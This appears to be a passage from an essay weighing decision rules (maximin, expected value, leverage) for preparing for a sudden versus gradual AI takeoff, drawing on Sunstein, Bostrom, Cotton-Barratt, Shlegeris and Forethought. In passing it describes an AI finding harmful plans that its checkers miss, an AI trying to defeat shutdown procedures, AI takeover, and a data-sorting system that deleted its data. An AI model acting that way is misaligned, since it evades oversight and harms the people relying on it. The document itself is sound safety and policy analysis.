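The condition about probabilities seems the easiest to meet, because there are no past takeoffs to count and forecasters have moved their dates by years in response to one report. Some critics reject the condition itself, arguing that every choice reveals a rough probability. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) concludes that deep uncertainty makes no sense in practical policymaking and that officials should state their probabilities openly and try to improve them.

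Sunstein replies that we can infer probabilities from anyone's choices, even his Labradors' when they hear a mysterious noise, but that this doesn't show the probabilities have any basis. He also quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who pointed out that a political scientist could assign a probability to Norway being a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. This reply seems right but incomplete.

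But Sunstein also distinguishes pure uncertainty, in which we know nothing about the odds, from bounded uncertainty, in which we know only that they lie between two limits. Bounded uncertainty is far more common in regulation, and it probably describes takeoff speed too. If everyone accepts a range as narrow as 10% to 30%, they know enough to pick gradual-first, and choosing by maximin would waste that knowledge. If people can agree only on 10% to 90%, each of the three plans has the highest expected score somewhere in the range, so the argument for maximin is much stronger.

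The condition about small gains is harder to meet. Sudden-first guarantees a score of at least 30, but in a gradual takeoff it scores 50 while gradual-first scores 80. A planner would have to care very little about the extra 30 points. Sunstein thinks governments cannot plausibly claim to care so little about what they would give up to limit climate change, because cutting emissions as fast as possible would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. He says much the same about AI, where eliminating every worst case would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money and health.

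A single measure can meet the condition even if a whole budget does not. If a government decides in advance who may order a laboratory to halt a training run, and takeoff turns out to be gradual, it has lost little more than some officials' time. Sunstein objects that the argument is then trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, whether or not they accepted maximin. But governments do neglect cheap precautions, so an argument that officials would accept if someone put it to them can still be useful. Phillips-Robins noted in 2022 that no public regulatory assessment in the United States had tried to calculate the value of preventing a pandemic or of regulating hostile AI.

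The remaining condition concerns outcomes that nobody could accept, and a permanent loss of control over AI is clearly one. However, Rawls's argument assumes that the cautious option avoids such outcomes, and sudden-first may not. It scores 30 in a sudden takeoff, against 10 for gradual-first, but the extra 20 points could mean either that people keep control or only that they face a different kind of disaster. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about pandemics, where no policy rules out the worst case.

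One option is to set a minimum acceptable outcome. Sunstein cites experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a rule for distributing income. Most participants chose the highest average income that left nobody below a decent minimum. They preferred this to Rawls's rule, which favours whoever is worst off, and to simply raising the average.

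A planner could do the same with takeoff scenarios. If she sets the floor at 20, sudden-first and mixed both meet it, and she would choose mixed unless she thought a sudden takeoff was more than 80% likely. With a floor of 28, only sudden-first meets it. With a floor of 35, no plan does, so she can't use the floor to choose between them. Worst-case planners and their critics would then disagree largely about what each preparation would achieve in a sudden takeoff, which engineers and officials can at least investigate.

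### Sunstein's later doubts

Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, tried to rebuild it in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*. He proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities. Faced with such risks, regulators might do best to identify the worst cases and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. He treated irreversible harms as a separate reason for precaution, and he allowed margins of safety for some lesser risks. A sudden takeoff that went badly could be both catastrophic and irreversible.

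His 2024 paper applies the same reasoning to AI and gives more attention to the costs. He sees serious problems with maximin if eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or potential "miracles", or create new uncertain risks. He also imagines a society that faces ten or twenty possible catastrophes of unknown likelihood and an equal number of very bad hazards whose odds it knows, some as high as 90%. If it follows maximin, it could spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the hazards with known odds, even the very likely ones.

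Sunstein suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. He thinks they can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. Suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin recommends a ban, but a government that can easily absorb $10 million has little reason to follow it.

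The same test favours mixed over sudden-first in the takeoff example. Compared with mixed, sudden-first gains 5 points in a sudden takeoff and loses 20 in a gradual one, which seems a bad trade unless those 5 points cover something vital. Choosing between sudden-first and gradual-first is harder, since the planner gains 20 points in one scenario and loses 30 in the other.

Despite these cautions, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has unknown odds and it would be unwise to wait and learn. He names AI as an example, and he accepts that we may end up taking too many precautions. He also says that no simple rule settles the hardest cases and that nothing in decision theory can replace judgement.

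If takeoff were sudden, a government that had waited to learn more would have little time to act on what it learned. That is a reason to prepare early, whether or not the government follows maximin.

### Tokson against Narayanan and Kapoor

In 2024 a similar disagreement arose over whether governments should act on extinction risk from AI at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, derive the figure from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

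Scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike by using theory to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts. There is no comparable record or theory for human extinction from AI, so estimates rest on judgement, and they differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI expert at the 75th percentile put it at 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate of the forecaster at the 25th percentile.

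A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, they would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of scoring better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone noticing from their scores.

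They conclude that a liberal state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give restrictions on the open release of AI models as an example. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. AI's path is uncertain, and he cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. He notes that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact odds, and argues that a rule against acting on controversial beliefs would invalidate a great many existing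 laws. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than either leaving the industry alone or waiting to see, and he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

Tokson also defends the estimates of extinction risk. Forecasters can divide extinction into steps, look for precedents for each, put a rough probability on each step, and multiply the probabilities. For example, AI already beats people at chess and many other narrow tasks. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it all, because that was the quickest method. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

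Tokson argues persuasively that a lack of exact odds doesn't justify inaction, but his case for maximin has a problem. If regulators can rely on the survey's 10% figure, they don't need maximin, because the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of regulation. If they can't rely on it, the survey is weaker evidence that the danger is substantial. Tokson could fairly reply that maximin needs the figures only to show that the risk is more than trivial, though the tournament's much lower figures weaken that reply somewhat.

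Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite difficulty, because their case that nobody has reliable probabilities supports a condition that Rawls and Gardiner set for worst-case planning. Their strongest objection is that people would be asked to give up something valuable for a speculative reason. This matches Rawls's condition that the gains given up must matter little, and Tokson partly concedes the point when he says that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked probably outweighed the harms. The two sides need not disagree about measures that take little from anyone, such as rehearsing a halt.

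Neither essay is specifically about takeoff speed, but the point about missing precedents applies to it. The measurements that AI companies have published since then make a sudden takeoff harder to dismiss as speculation, but they don't establish odds that everyone would accept.

### Remote possibilities

The economist John Harsanyi made the classic objection to maximin in 1975. He imagined a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she would have to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

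Phillips-Robins gives the example of a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years. But experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious problem that would harm millions of people. A regulator who followed maximin would reject the drug.

Defenders of maximin can rightly reply that neither example meets Rawls's conditions, since the traveller and the regulator both know the odds roughly and have a lot to gain. Sunstein gives a similar reply to the objection that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. He points out that the objection assumes known probabilities, and that without them a preference for the safer option doesn't imply any particular attitude to a one-in-a-million chance. He grants that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If we know that a disaster has between a 0.02% and a 0.05% chance, someone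 who insists on eliminating it whatever the cost is paying far too much.

Harsanyi's objection is therefore fairly weak against preparing for a sudden takeoff, because several serious forecasters consider one quite likely. It is stronger against preparing for very extreme versions, such as a takeoff that is over in an hour.

The philosopher Rush Stewart raises a more technical objection in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024). Stewart considers a rule under which a planner must reject whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, and may choose either if the chances are equal. Suppose two plans have the same chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to leave displaced workers with new jobs if all goes well. Surely the planner should prefer that plan, but under the rule both are equally acceptable. Stewart proves that the rule contradicts the principle that,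 other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. The contradiction remains even if we cannot compare the likelihood of some events or the value of some outcomes. Stewart proves a similar result for a version of the rule without the part about equal chances.

A planner can avoid the problem by giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule of this kind. Lara Buchak, a philosopher, starts from an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that a cautious person sets below its probability. In one of her examples the weight is the square of the probability, so an 80% chance of something better counts as only 64%. If p is the probability of a sudden takeoff, a plan that scores a in a sudden takeoff and b in a gradual one, with b higher than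 a, is then worth

a + (1 − p)² × (b − a).

At a 20% chance of sudden takeoff, this comes to 54.8 for gradual-first, 53.8 for mixed and 42.8 for sudden-first. Mixed becomes the best plan once the chance passes about 23%, compared with 40% under expected value, and sudden-first becomes the best at about 55% instead of 80%. This kind of caution moves the planner partway towards preparing for a sudden takeoff, and she can still see what she gives up by preparing.

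Buchak thinks that reasonable people can differ widely in how cautious they are, and that these differences matter most in a gamble people take only once, as takeoff would be. She argues that when a policy affects people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This is a better reason for governments to lean towards the worst case than the mere absence of odds. Her *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) concludes that the precautionary principle is better justified by aversion to risk than by aversion to unknown odds. Her rule needs probabilities, however, so a planner without agreed odds would have to apply it across a range of probabilities.

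### Risk on every side

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle in 2002 was that it forbids every course of action, including inaction. A ban on nuclear power pushes countries towards coal, which has risks of its own. Regulators who require extensive tests of new medicines protect people from unsafe drugs but also delay safe ones.

An expensive rule can itself cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. One proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six lives a year to more than a hundred. By the most pessimistic estimate, spending $200 million could itself lead to about 30 deaths. Sunstein doesn't endorse that estimate, but he notes that reasonable people believe it, which is all that the strong precautionary principle requires.

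Phillips-Robins argues that a strict reading of the precautionary principle would forbid both building AI, because it might destroy humanity, and not building it, because it might cure the worst diseases.

Defenders can answer that the principle corrects a bias. Officials often neglect distant or unfamiliar dangers, so a rule that pushes them the other way may do good on balance. Sunstein accepts that this is sometimes true, but he notes that the people who would benefit from a new technology can be just as easy to overlook. Maximin avoids paralysis because it ranks plans by how bad their worst outcomes are, which let it choose among the three risky plans in the example. It gives no guidance if the worst outcome is equally bad under every plan, which would happen if human extinction remained possible whatever the planner did and she gave it the same score each time.

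Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that delay is dangerous too. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today can expect 40 more years on average. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, it could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below

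1 − 40/1,400,

or about 97%.

He then asks how long it would be worth waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Let r be the rate at which the danger falls, m₀ today's yearly death rate (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate after a success (1 in 1,400). Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research halves the danger every year, this threshold is about 3.4%, and people who start with a 20% risk should wait about two and a half years. If research removes only a tenth of the danger each year, the threshold is about 18.6%, and the same people should wait only eight months, because further waiting gains them too little. At that slower rate, people who start with a 50% risk should wait more than nine years. Most of the best delays in Bostrom's models are modest, but they are longer if people discount the distant future or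 value additional years less as their lives get longer.

These numbers include only people who are already alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but cites his 2003 paper, which showed that when future people are counted, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. The calculation also assumes that a successful superintelligence would almost abolish ageing. Someone who doubts that would accept much less risk. If the gain were only 20 extra years of life, the threshold would fall to one third.

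Bostrom's argument undermines Rawls's condition about small gains, at least for preparations that slow AI down, since people who die during a delay lose whatever the technology would have given them. It has little bearing on preparations that don't cause delay, such as protecting model weights. It also gives one reason to prepare for a sudden takeoff. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the system itself, so in many of his scenarios the best policy is to build that system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. In a sudden takeoff, developers could pause then only if someone had already arranged for it.

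### Who lists the scenarios?

Even a planner who meets Rawls's conditions has to decide which scenarios to include. The example has mostly had two so far, a sudden takeoff and a gradual one. Suppose she adds a scenario in which rival companies or countries see her preparations, conclude that she expects a sudden takeoff, and race to get there first. Whether preparation would really provoke a race is a separate question. For illustration, sudden-first scores 5 in this scenario because it is the most conspicuous plan, while mixed scores 15 and gradual-first scores 20.

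| Plan | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Rivals race in response | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden-first | 30 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradual-first | 10 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Mixed | 25 | 70 | 15 | **15** |

Maximin now selects the mixed plan, although none of the original scores has changed and nobody has estimated how likely a race is. The result also depends on the guessed scores for the race. If the mixed plan scored 9 there, maximin would select gradual-first, and if sudden-first scored 16, it would select sudden-first again. Minimax regret is more stable here, since it selects the mixed plan with or without the race scenario.

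If the planner also adds the previous section's scenario of a takeoff so fast that preparation barely helps, maximin switches to gradual-first. The same rule has now given her three different recommendations from the same plans, and each change came from adding one more scenario. When an official says that a policy prepares for "the worst case", it helps to know which cases she considered.

Philosophers have tried to limit the list by requiring that outcomes be plausible. Besides Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic, Hopster mentions Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and a similar proposal based on the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Phillips-Robins objects that such tests still depend on probabilities. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% chance of a dangerous germ escaping from a laboratory is not, and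 nobody can set those thresholds without numbers. Precise thresholds do require numbers, but rough judgements do not. Most people could agree that a race between rivals is plausible and a ten-second takeoff is not, without agreeing on the odds of either.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was criticising an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests that for a risk to the whole species,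 the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, is a crude upper bound on what we should accept.

Price's rule sets a low bar for which dangers deserve attention, and a sudden takeoff certainly meets it. The rule works badly with maximin, however, because a low bar admits many remote scenarios, and a planner using maximin would then base the whole budget on the most extreme one. A planner who follows Price's rule would do better to combine it with a decision rule that also gives some weight to the other scenarios, such as Buchak's.

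## Can expected value favour preparing for an unlikely sudden takeoff?

A planner who maximises expected value can sensibly aim most of her effort at a scenario that she considers unlikely, without adopting maximin or any special caution. The reason is leverage, which means how much difference one more unit of work makes if a given scenario comes true. The expected value of one more unit of work aimed at a scenario is

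probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario.

Suppose a year of a researcher's time would raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point if spent preparing for a sudden takeoff that then happens, but by only a tenth of a point if spent preparing for a gradual takeoff that then happens. The planner should spend the year on the sudden case if she thinks it is more than about 9% likely.

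### Research and strategy in a sudden takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) applied this reasoning in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, a short note for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They thought a gradual takeoff would probably go better. Nobody yet knows exactly what form advanced AI will take, but during a gradual takeoff safety researchers could study the systems as they developed, which might make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined support on the scale of work on climate change or beyond it, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done until then. Several developers would probably have comparable systems, so one faulty system would be less likely to determine the outcome, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that having several developers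 was better overall.

They concluded that safety researchers should generally focus on a sudden takeoff now. Little work would get done in that case, so each extra piece would count for more, and researchers could treat this focus as hedging even if they hoped for a gradual takeoff.

Someone working on a technical method has almost no influence on takeoff speed and can take it as given, but someone deciding which kinds of AI to promote may affect how likely a sudden takeoff is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore called it a mistake to assume a sudden takeoff when choosing a strategic direction. They thought a gradual takeoff was much better, so they wanted people to push towards one wherever they could.

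Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. People worried about safety had argued against building it because it would be hard to understand and control. If takeoff were certain to be sudden, that argument would be decisive. But a system that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a sudden takeoff less likely. They therefore suggested that we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI after all.

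### How unlikely is too unlikely?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave no formula for leverage, but Cotton-Barratt worked one out in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose a problem is solved once people have put in D units of work, and nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. He suggests treating every doubling of D as equally likely, over some range from x to y. The chance that z units will be enough is then

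log(z/x) / log(y/x),

and the extra chance from one more unit is

1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

The value of the next unit is therefore inversely proportional to the total. If the range runs from 10 to 100,000 units, 100 units give a 25% chance of success and 10,000 give 75%. Adding 100 units to the first 100 raises the chance by about 7.5 points, while adding 100 to 10,000 raises it by about 0.1 points.

Now suppose people would do 100 units of work before a sudden takeoff and 10,000 before they needed a solution in a gradual one. If the problem is otherwise the same, the next unit is worth 100 times as much in the sudden case, and the planner should aim it there whenever the probability of a sudden takeoff exceeds

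100 / (100 + 10,000),

or about 1%. If the gradual figure is 1,000 units, the break-even probability is about 9%. With hundreds of times as much work in a gradual takeoff, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined, it would be half a percent or less.

These thresholds apply to the next unit of work, not to the whole budget. Suppose a planner thinks a sudden takeoff is 20% likely, and the totals are 100 units of work for the sudden case and 10,000 for the gradual one. The next unit is then 25 times as valuable in the sudden case. This advantage shrinks as she adds work there and disappears at 2,500 units, when the totals are in the same 20 to 80 ratio as the probabilities. Under this model, each scenario ought to end up with work in proportion to its probability. The sudden case gets more than its share of today's effort only because other people will supply most of the gradual case's share later.

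This changes the scores in the earlier example more than it changes the decision rule. In a gradual takeoff, sudden-first scored 50 and gradual-first scored 80, so sudden-first had a higher expected score than gradual-first only if a sudden takeoff was more than 60% likely. But if other people would later do nearly everything the sudden-first planner neglected, sudden-first might score 78 in a gradual takeoff. Its expected score would then be higher than gradual-first's whenever the chance of a sudden takeoff was above about 9%.

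The economist Robin Hanson accepted part of this reasoning in 2017 but drew the opposite conclusion. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared AI systems to companies and cities, which are already more powerful than any individual and mostly stay under control. Their owners lose money if they lose control, and law, competition and social norms also restrain them. He concluded that outsiders can mostly wait and deal with problems as they arise, unless one small team's system might outgrow the rest of the world within hours or months. Hanson had debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, and thought this scenario far less likely than Yudkowsky did, so he saw much less value in working on AI risk early.

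Expected value can favour preparing for a sudden takeoff even if one is unlikely. For someone who put the probability at 3%, aiming the next unit of safety work at a sudden takeoff would still be three times as valuable as aiming it at a gradual one, given totals of 100 and 10,000. But Hanson's question was broader. The break-even sums only compare two uses of a safety budget. They don't show whether the budget should be large or whether the money would do more good outside AI. Hanson suspected that early work is nearly useless because nobody knows how future systems will be built. If he was right, aiming that work at the more valuable scenario doesn't help much.

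The figure of 100 units may also be too low. AI systems would do much of the research during a sudden takeoff, and if developers assigned some of them to safety, they could do a lot of safety work in a few months. If they added 900 units, the total would be 1,000 and the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 9%. It would be unwise to count on this, because developers would have to trust the systems enough to use their results, and the safety work would compete with the company's other research for chips.

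Cotton-Barratt also describes cases where his assumption fails because the problem includes a large routine part whose size is known in advance. If making AI safe took at least 1,000 units of testing, 100 units would achieve nothing in a sudden takeoff, and neither would the 101st. A planner who could add only 50 units should ignore the sudden case, but one who could add several thousand might still prepare for it.

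### When early work attracts more work

Work done today may also lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to measure how much this matters. His report is about AI timelines and compares AI of roughly human level arriving "soon" (within 20 years) or "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He thought "later" much more likely and asked whether safety researchers should still aim at "soon".

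He built two models, deliberately biased in different directions, and collected guesses for their inputs from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. One model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do. The median guesses were that "soon" was 0.22 times as likely as "later", that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to "soon", and that "later" would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so in this model an extra unit of work aimed at "soon" was worth about three times as much as one aimed at "later".

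In the other model, work attracts more work. Raising the total done so far by 1% keeps the total 1% higher from then on, so the planner needs to know only how much work each problem has already received. The median guess was that "later" had received three times as much work as "soon". Multiplying 0.22 by three gives 0.66 as the value of "soon" work relative to "later" work, so "later" work is about 1.5 times as valuable.

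The guesses varied so much that the model without growth gives about 0.1 with the lowest guess for every input and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. He concluded only that neither kind of work was orders of magnitude better than the other and, more tentatively, that "soon" deserved more attention than it was getting. He suspected that people avoid work on unlikely scenarios partly because they hate looking silly. If someone spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance, it probably won't happen, and afterwards the chance will seem to have been zero all along.

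The break-even probability also depends on how fast the field can grow. Suppose a unit of work spent now on training researchers would produce 30 units during a gradual takeoff but no extra work during a sudden one, because there would be no time. With totals of 100 units for the sudden case and 10,000 for the gradual one, the break-even probability for direct work on the sudden case rises from 1% to about 23%. A planner choosing between a technical project for the sudden case and a training programme for the gradual one needs an estimate of the field's growth rate, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord's note does not provide.

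### Believing the worst and working on it

People who discuss leverage often sound as if they are predicting disaster. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, tried to clear up this confusion in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) by listing several reasons why someone might assume that things will go badly. He thinks people often mix these reasons up.

One reason to plan for the worst case is that an adversary may be looking for it. If ten clever people check the plans of an AI that wants to harm them, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, even if harmful plans are rare. Another reason is that bad outcomes may be common. Training searches through possible AI systems, and most of those it could find may have goals that nobody intended. But training doesn't favour bad systems. If half of the systems it might find were safe, people would have a 50% chance of getting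 a safe one, whereas an adversary would pick a dangerous one every time. Shlegeris says he had confused these two reasons himself.

A pessimistic assumption can also lead to a general solution. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a code that survives constant spying will also work in easier conditions. Planning for unlikely failures can also make sense when a project faces many of them. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the workers labelling data for an AI and corrupts the data. He doesn't think this is likely, but he thinks there may be a hundred failures about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, at least one would happen about 63% of the time. He also passes on his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

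Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may still work on the cases where it happens because of leverage, meaning that their work makes the most difference there. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, proposed dividing the whole list of reasons between two questions, when to believe that things will go badly and when to focus on the worlds where they do.

Phuong's division is useful for thinking about takeoff speed. Nobody is choosing the speed in order to hurt the planner, although companies that race each other do push it upwards. The argument from an adversary therefore gives the planner little reason to believe that a takeoff will be sudden. But it gives the planner a strong reason to design shutdown procedures on the assumption that the AI system might try to defeat them, whatever the takeoff speed. Shlegeris combines the two positions, agreeing with Yudkowsky about searching for systems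 that would withstand an adversary but giving less weight to very fast takeoffs.

How a planner should answer a sceptic depends on why she is preparing for a sudden takeoff. If she believes that one is likely, she has to defend that forecast. If she is relying on leverage, she can agree that it is unlikely and should defend her estimates of how much work each scenario will get and what that work could achieve. In that case, she also has no grounds for telling the public to expect a sudden takeoff.

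### Where effort counts most

Shlegeris's case for working on the bad scenarios rests on an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. Suppose w is the progress made on safety and d is the difficulty of the problem, and suppose that the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − w)).

The gain from a little more progress is then P × (1 − P). It is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, and 0.0099 when the chance is either 1% or 99%. The same effort therefore achieves about 25 times as much in an evenly balanced case as in one that is almost certain to end well or badly.

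Shlegeris inferred that most researchers who worry about AI should work on scenarios worse than they expect, because many of them put the chance of disaster well below 50%. Those who think disaster is more likely than not should work on scenarios better than they expect.

Yudkowsky had made the pessimist's version of the argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In it, an investor asks a security expert to help a careless company building drones to trade goods in poor countries. The investor says that raising the company's chance of success from nothing to 10% would be well worth the trouble. The expert replies that the odds against the company are perhaps 1,000,000 to 1 and that some polite advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, so the chance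 of success rounds to 0% either way.

The expert would gladly help a project with a 15% chance. If the advice multiplied the project's odds by five, as it would have for the drone company, that chance would rise to about 47%.

Suppose a planner thinks people would have a 99% chance of coming through a gradual takeoff safely and a 50% chance in a sudden one. By this reasoning, if she considers only the curve, she should work on the sudden case if its probability is above about 4%. If she instead thinks the chances are 50% in a gradual takeoff and 1% in a sudden one, she should work on the gradual case unless a sudden takeoff is more than about 96% likely. Two planners who agree about takeoff speed could therefore reasonably choose opposite projects because they disagree about the chances of a safe outcome.

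These figures assume that one more unit of work adds the same amount of progress in either case. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's note, a reader raised the possibility that progress follows a curve instead. According to the reply, this should change their argument only modestly, because nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is. The reply added that the curve might be right if progress depends on the logarithm of the work done. In that case, a unit of work would probably add more progress near the bottom of the curve than in the middle, because people would have done so little work there.

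The table shows how much this matters. The third column uses only the curve. The fourth also divides the gain by the work already done in each case, using the same totals of 100 and 10,000.

| Chance of success if sudden | Chance of success if gradual | Break-even probability, curve alone | Break-even probability, allowing for total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 50% | 74% | 3% |
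| 1% | 50% | 96% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 99.6% | 71% |

The row with chances of 1% and 50% is probably the most natural for the same problem at two takeoff speeds. If doubling the work doubles the odds of success, a hundred times as much work raises a 1% chance of success to about 50%. The break-even probability is then 20%, compared with 1% when every doubling of difficulty was equally likely. The scarcity of work in a sudden takeoff still favours preparing for it, but much less for someone who thinks 100 units of work would almost certainly fail.

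So the leverage argument is strongest for people who expect a gradual takeoff to go well and think a sudden one could go well or badly. Anyone who considers a sudden takeoff hopeless has little reason to spend money preparing for one.

### What success would be worth

Leverage as described so far covers only the chance of avoiding disaster. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also takes into account how good the future would be if people did avoid it. This rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about timelines. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

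Forethought separates two ways to do good. Reducing the risk of AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Improving that future, for example by preventing an AI-enabled coup, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that takeover doesn't happen. People who argue that short timelines have higher leverage usually consider only reducing the risk.

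To estimate the value of a future without takeover, Mia and Will each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. The product is roughly the chance of reaching a future close to the best possible one.

| Chance that the world... | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoids control by a handful of people | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
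| avoids other global catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| gives power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| avoids failures of reflection and cooperation | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| **All four** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.044** | **0.068** |

On Mia's figures the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI automates its own research in 2035 as it would be in 2027, and on Will's it is worth 1.54 times as much. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore aim at the 2027 world only if she could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there, before allowing for how likely each world is. The authors thought the main problem with 2027 was the greater risk that a few people seize power. They rated 2045 below 2035 too, chiefly because China would be more likely to lead and they expected power to be more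 concentrated if it did. (Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, although the table gives 0.14, so her gap between 2035 and 2045 should be a little smaller.)

Forethought gives different advice to different groups. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should probably focus on the 2027 world, where they may well reduce the risk 1.5 times as much. Funders should focus closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, because new projects take time to build and new researchers take time to train. With longer timelines, funders might also be able to pay for controllable AI labour, which would let them spend far more. Forethought tentatively advises people trying to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover to focus on timelines of ten years or more, when survival is more likely and their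 improvements are therefore more likely to matter.

Money and skills also grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. But some work cannot wait. Students reached now and politicians supported in junior posts may matter only in ten or twenty years, and spending more later could not make up for a delay. This weakens the assumption behind the low break-even probabilities, that other people will fill whatever gaps a planner leaves in the gradual case.

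The authors describe several of their numbers as "illegible guesses" and consider many of their simplifying assumptions too strong. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make 2027 come out best. They initially expected the longest timelines to score highest, and changed their minds partly because they had underrated the effect of China's position. Their main claim is that planners should ask what success would be worth in each scenario, which seems right even if every figure in the table is wrong.

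### From timelines to takeoff speed

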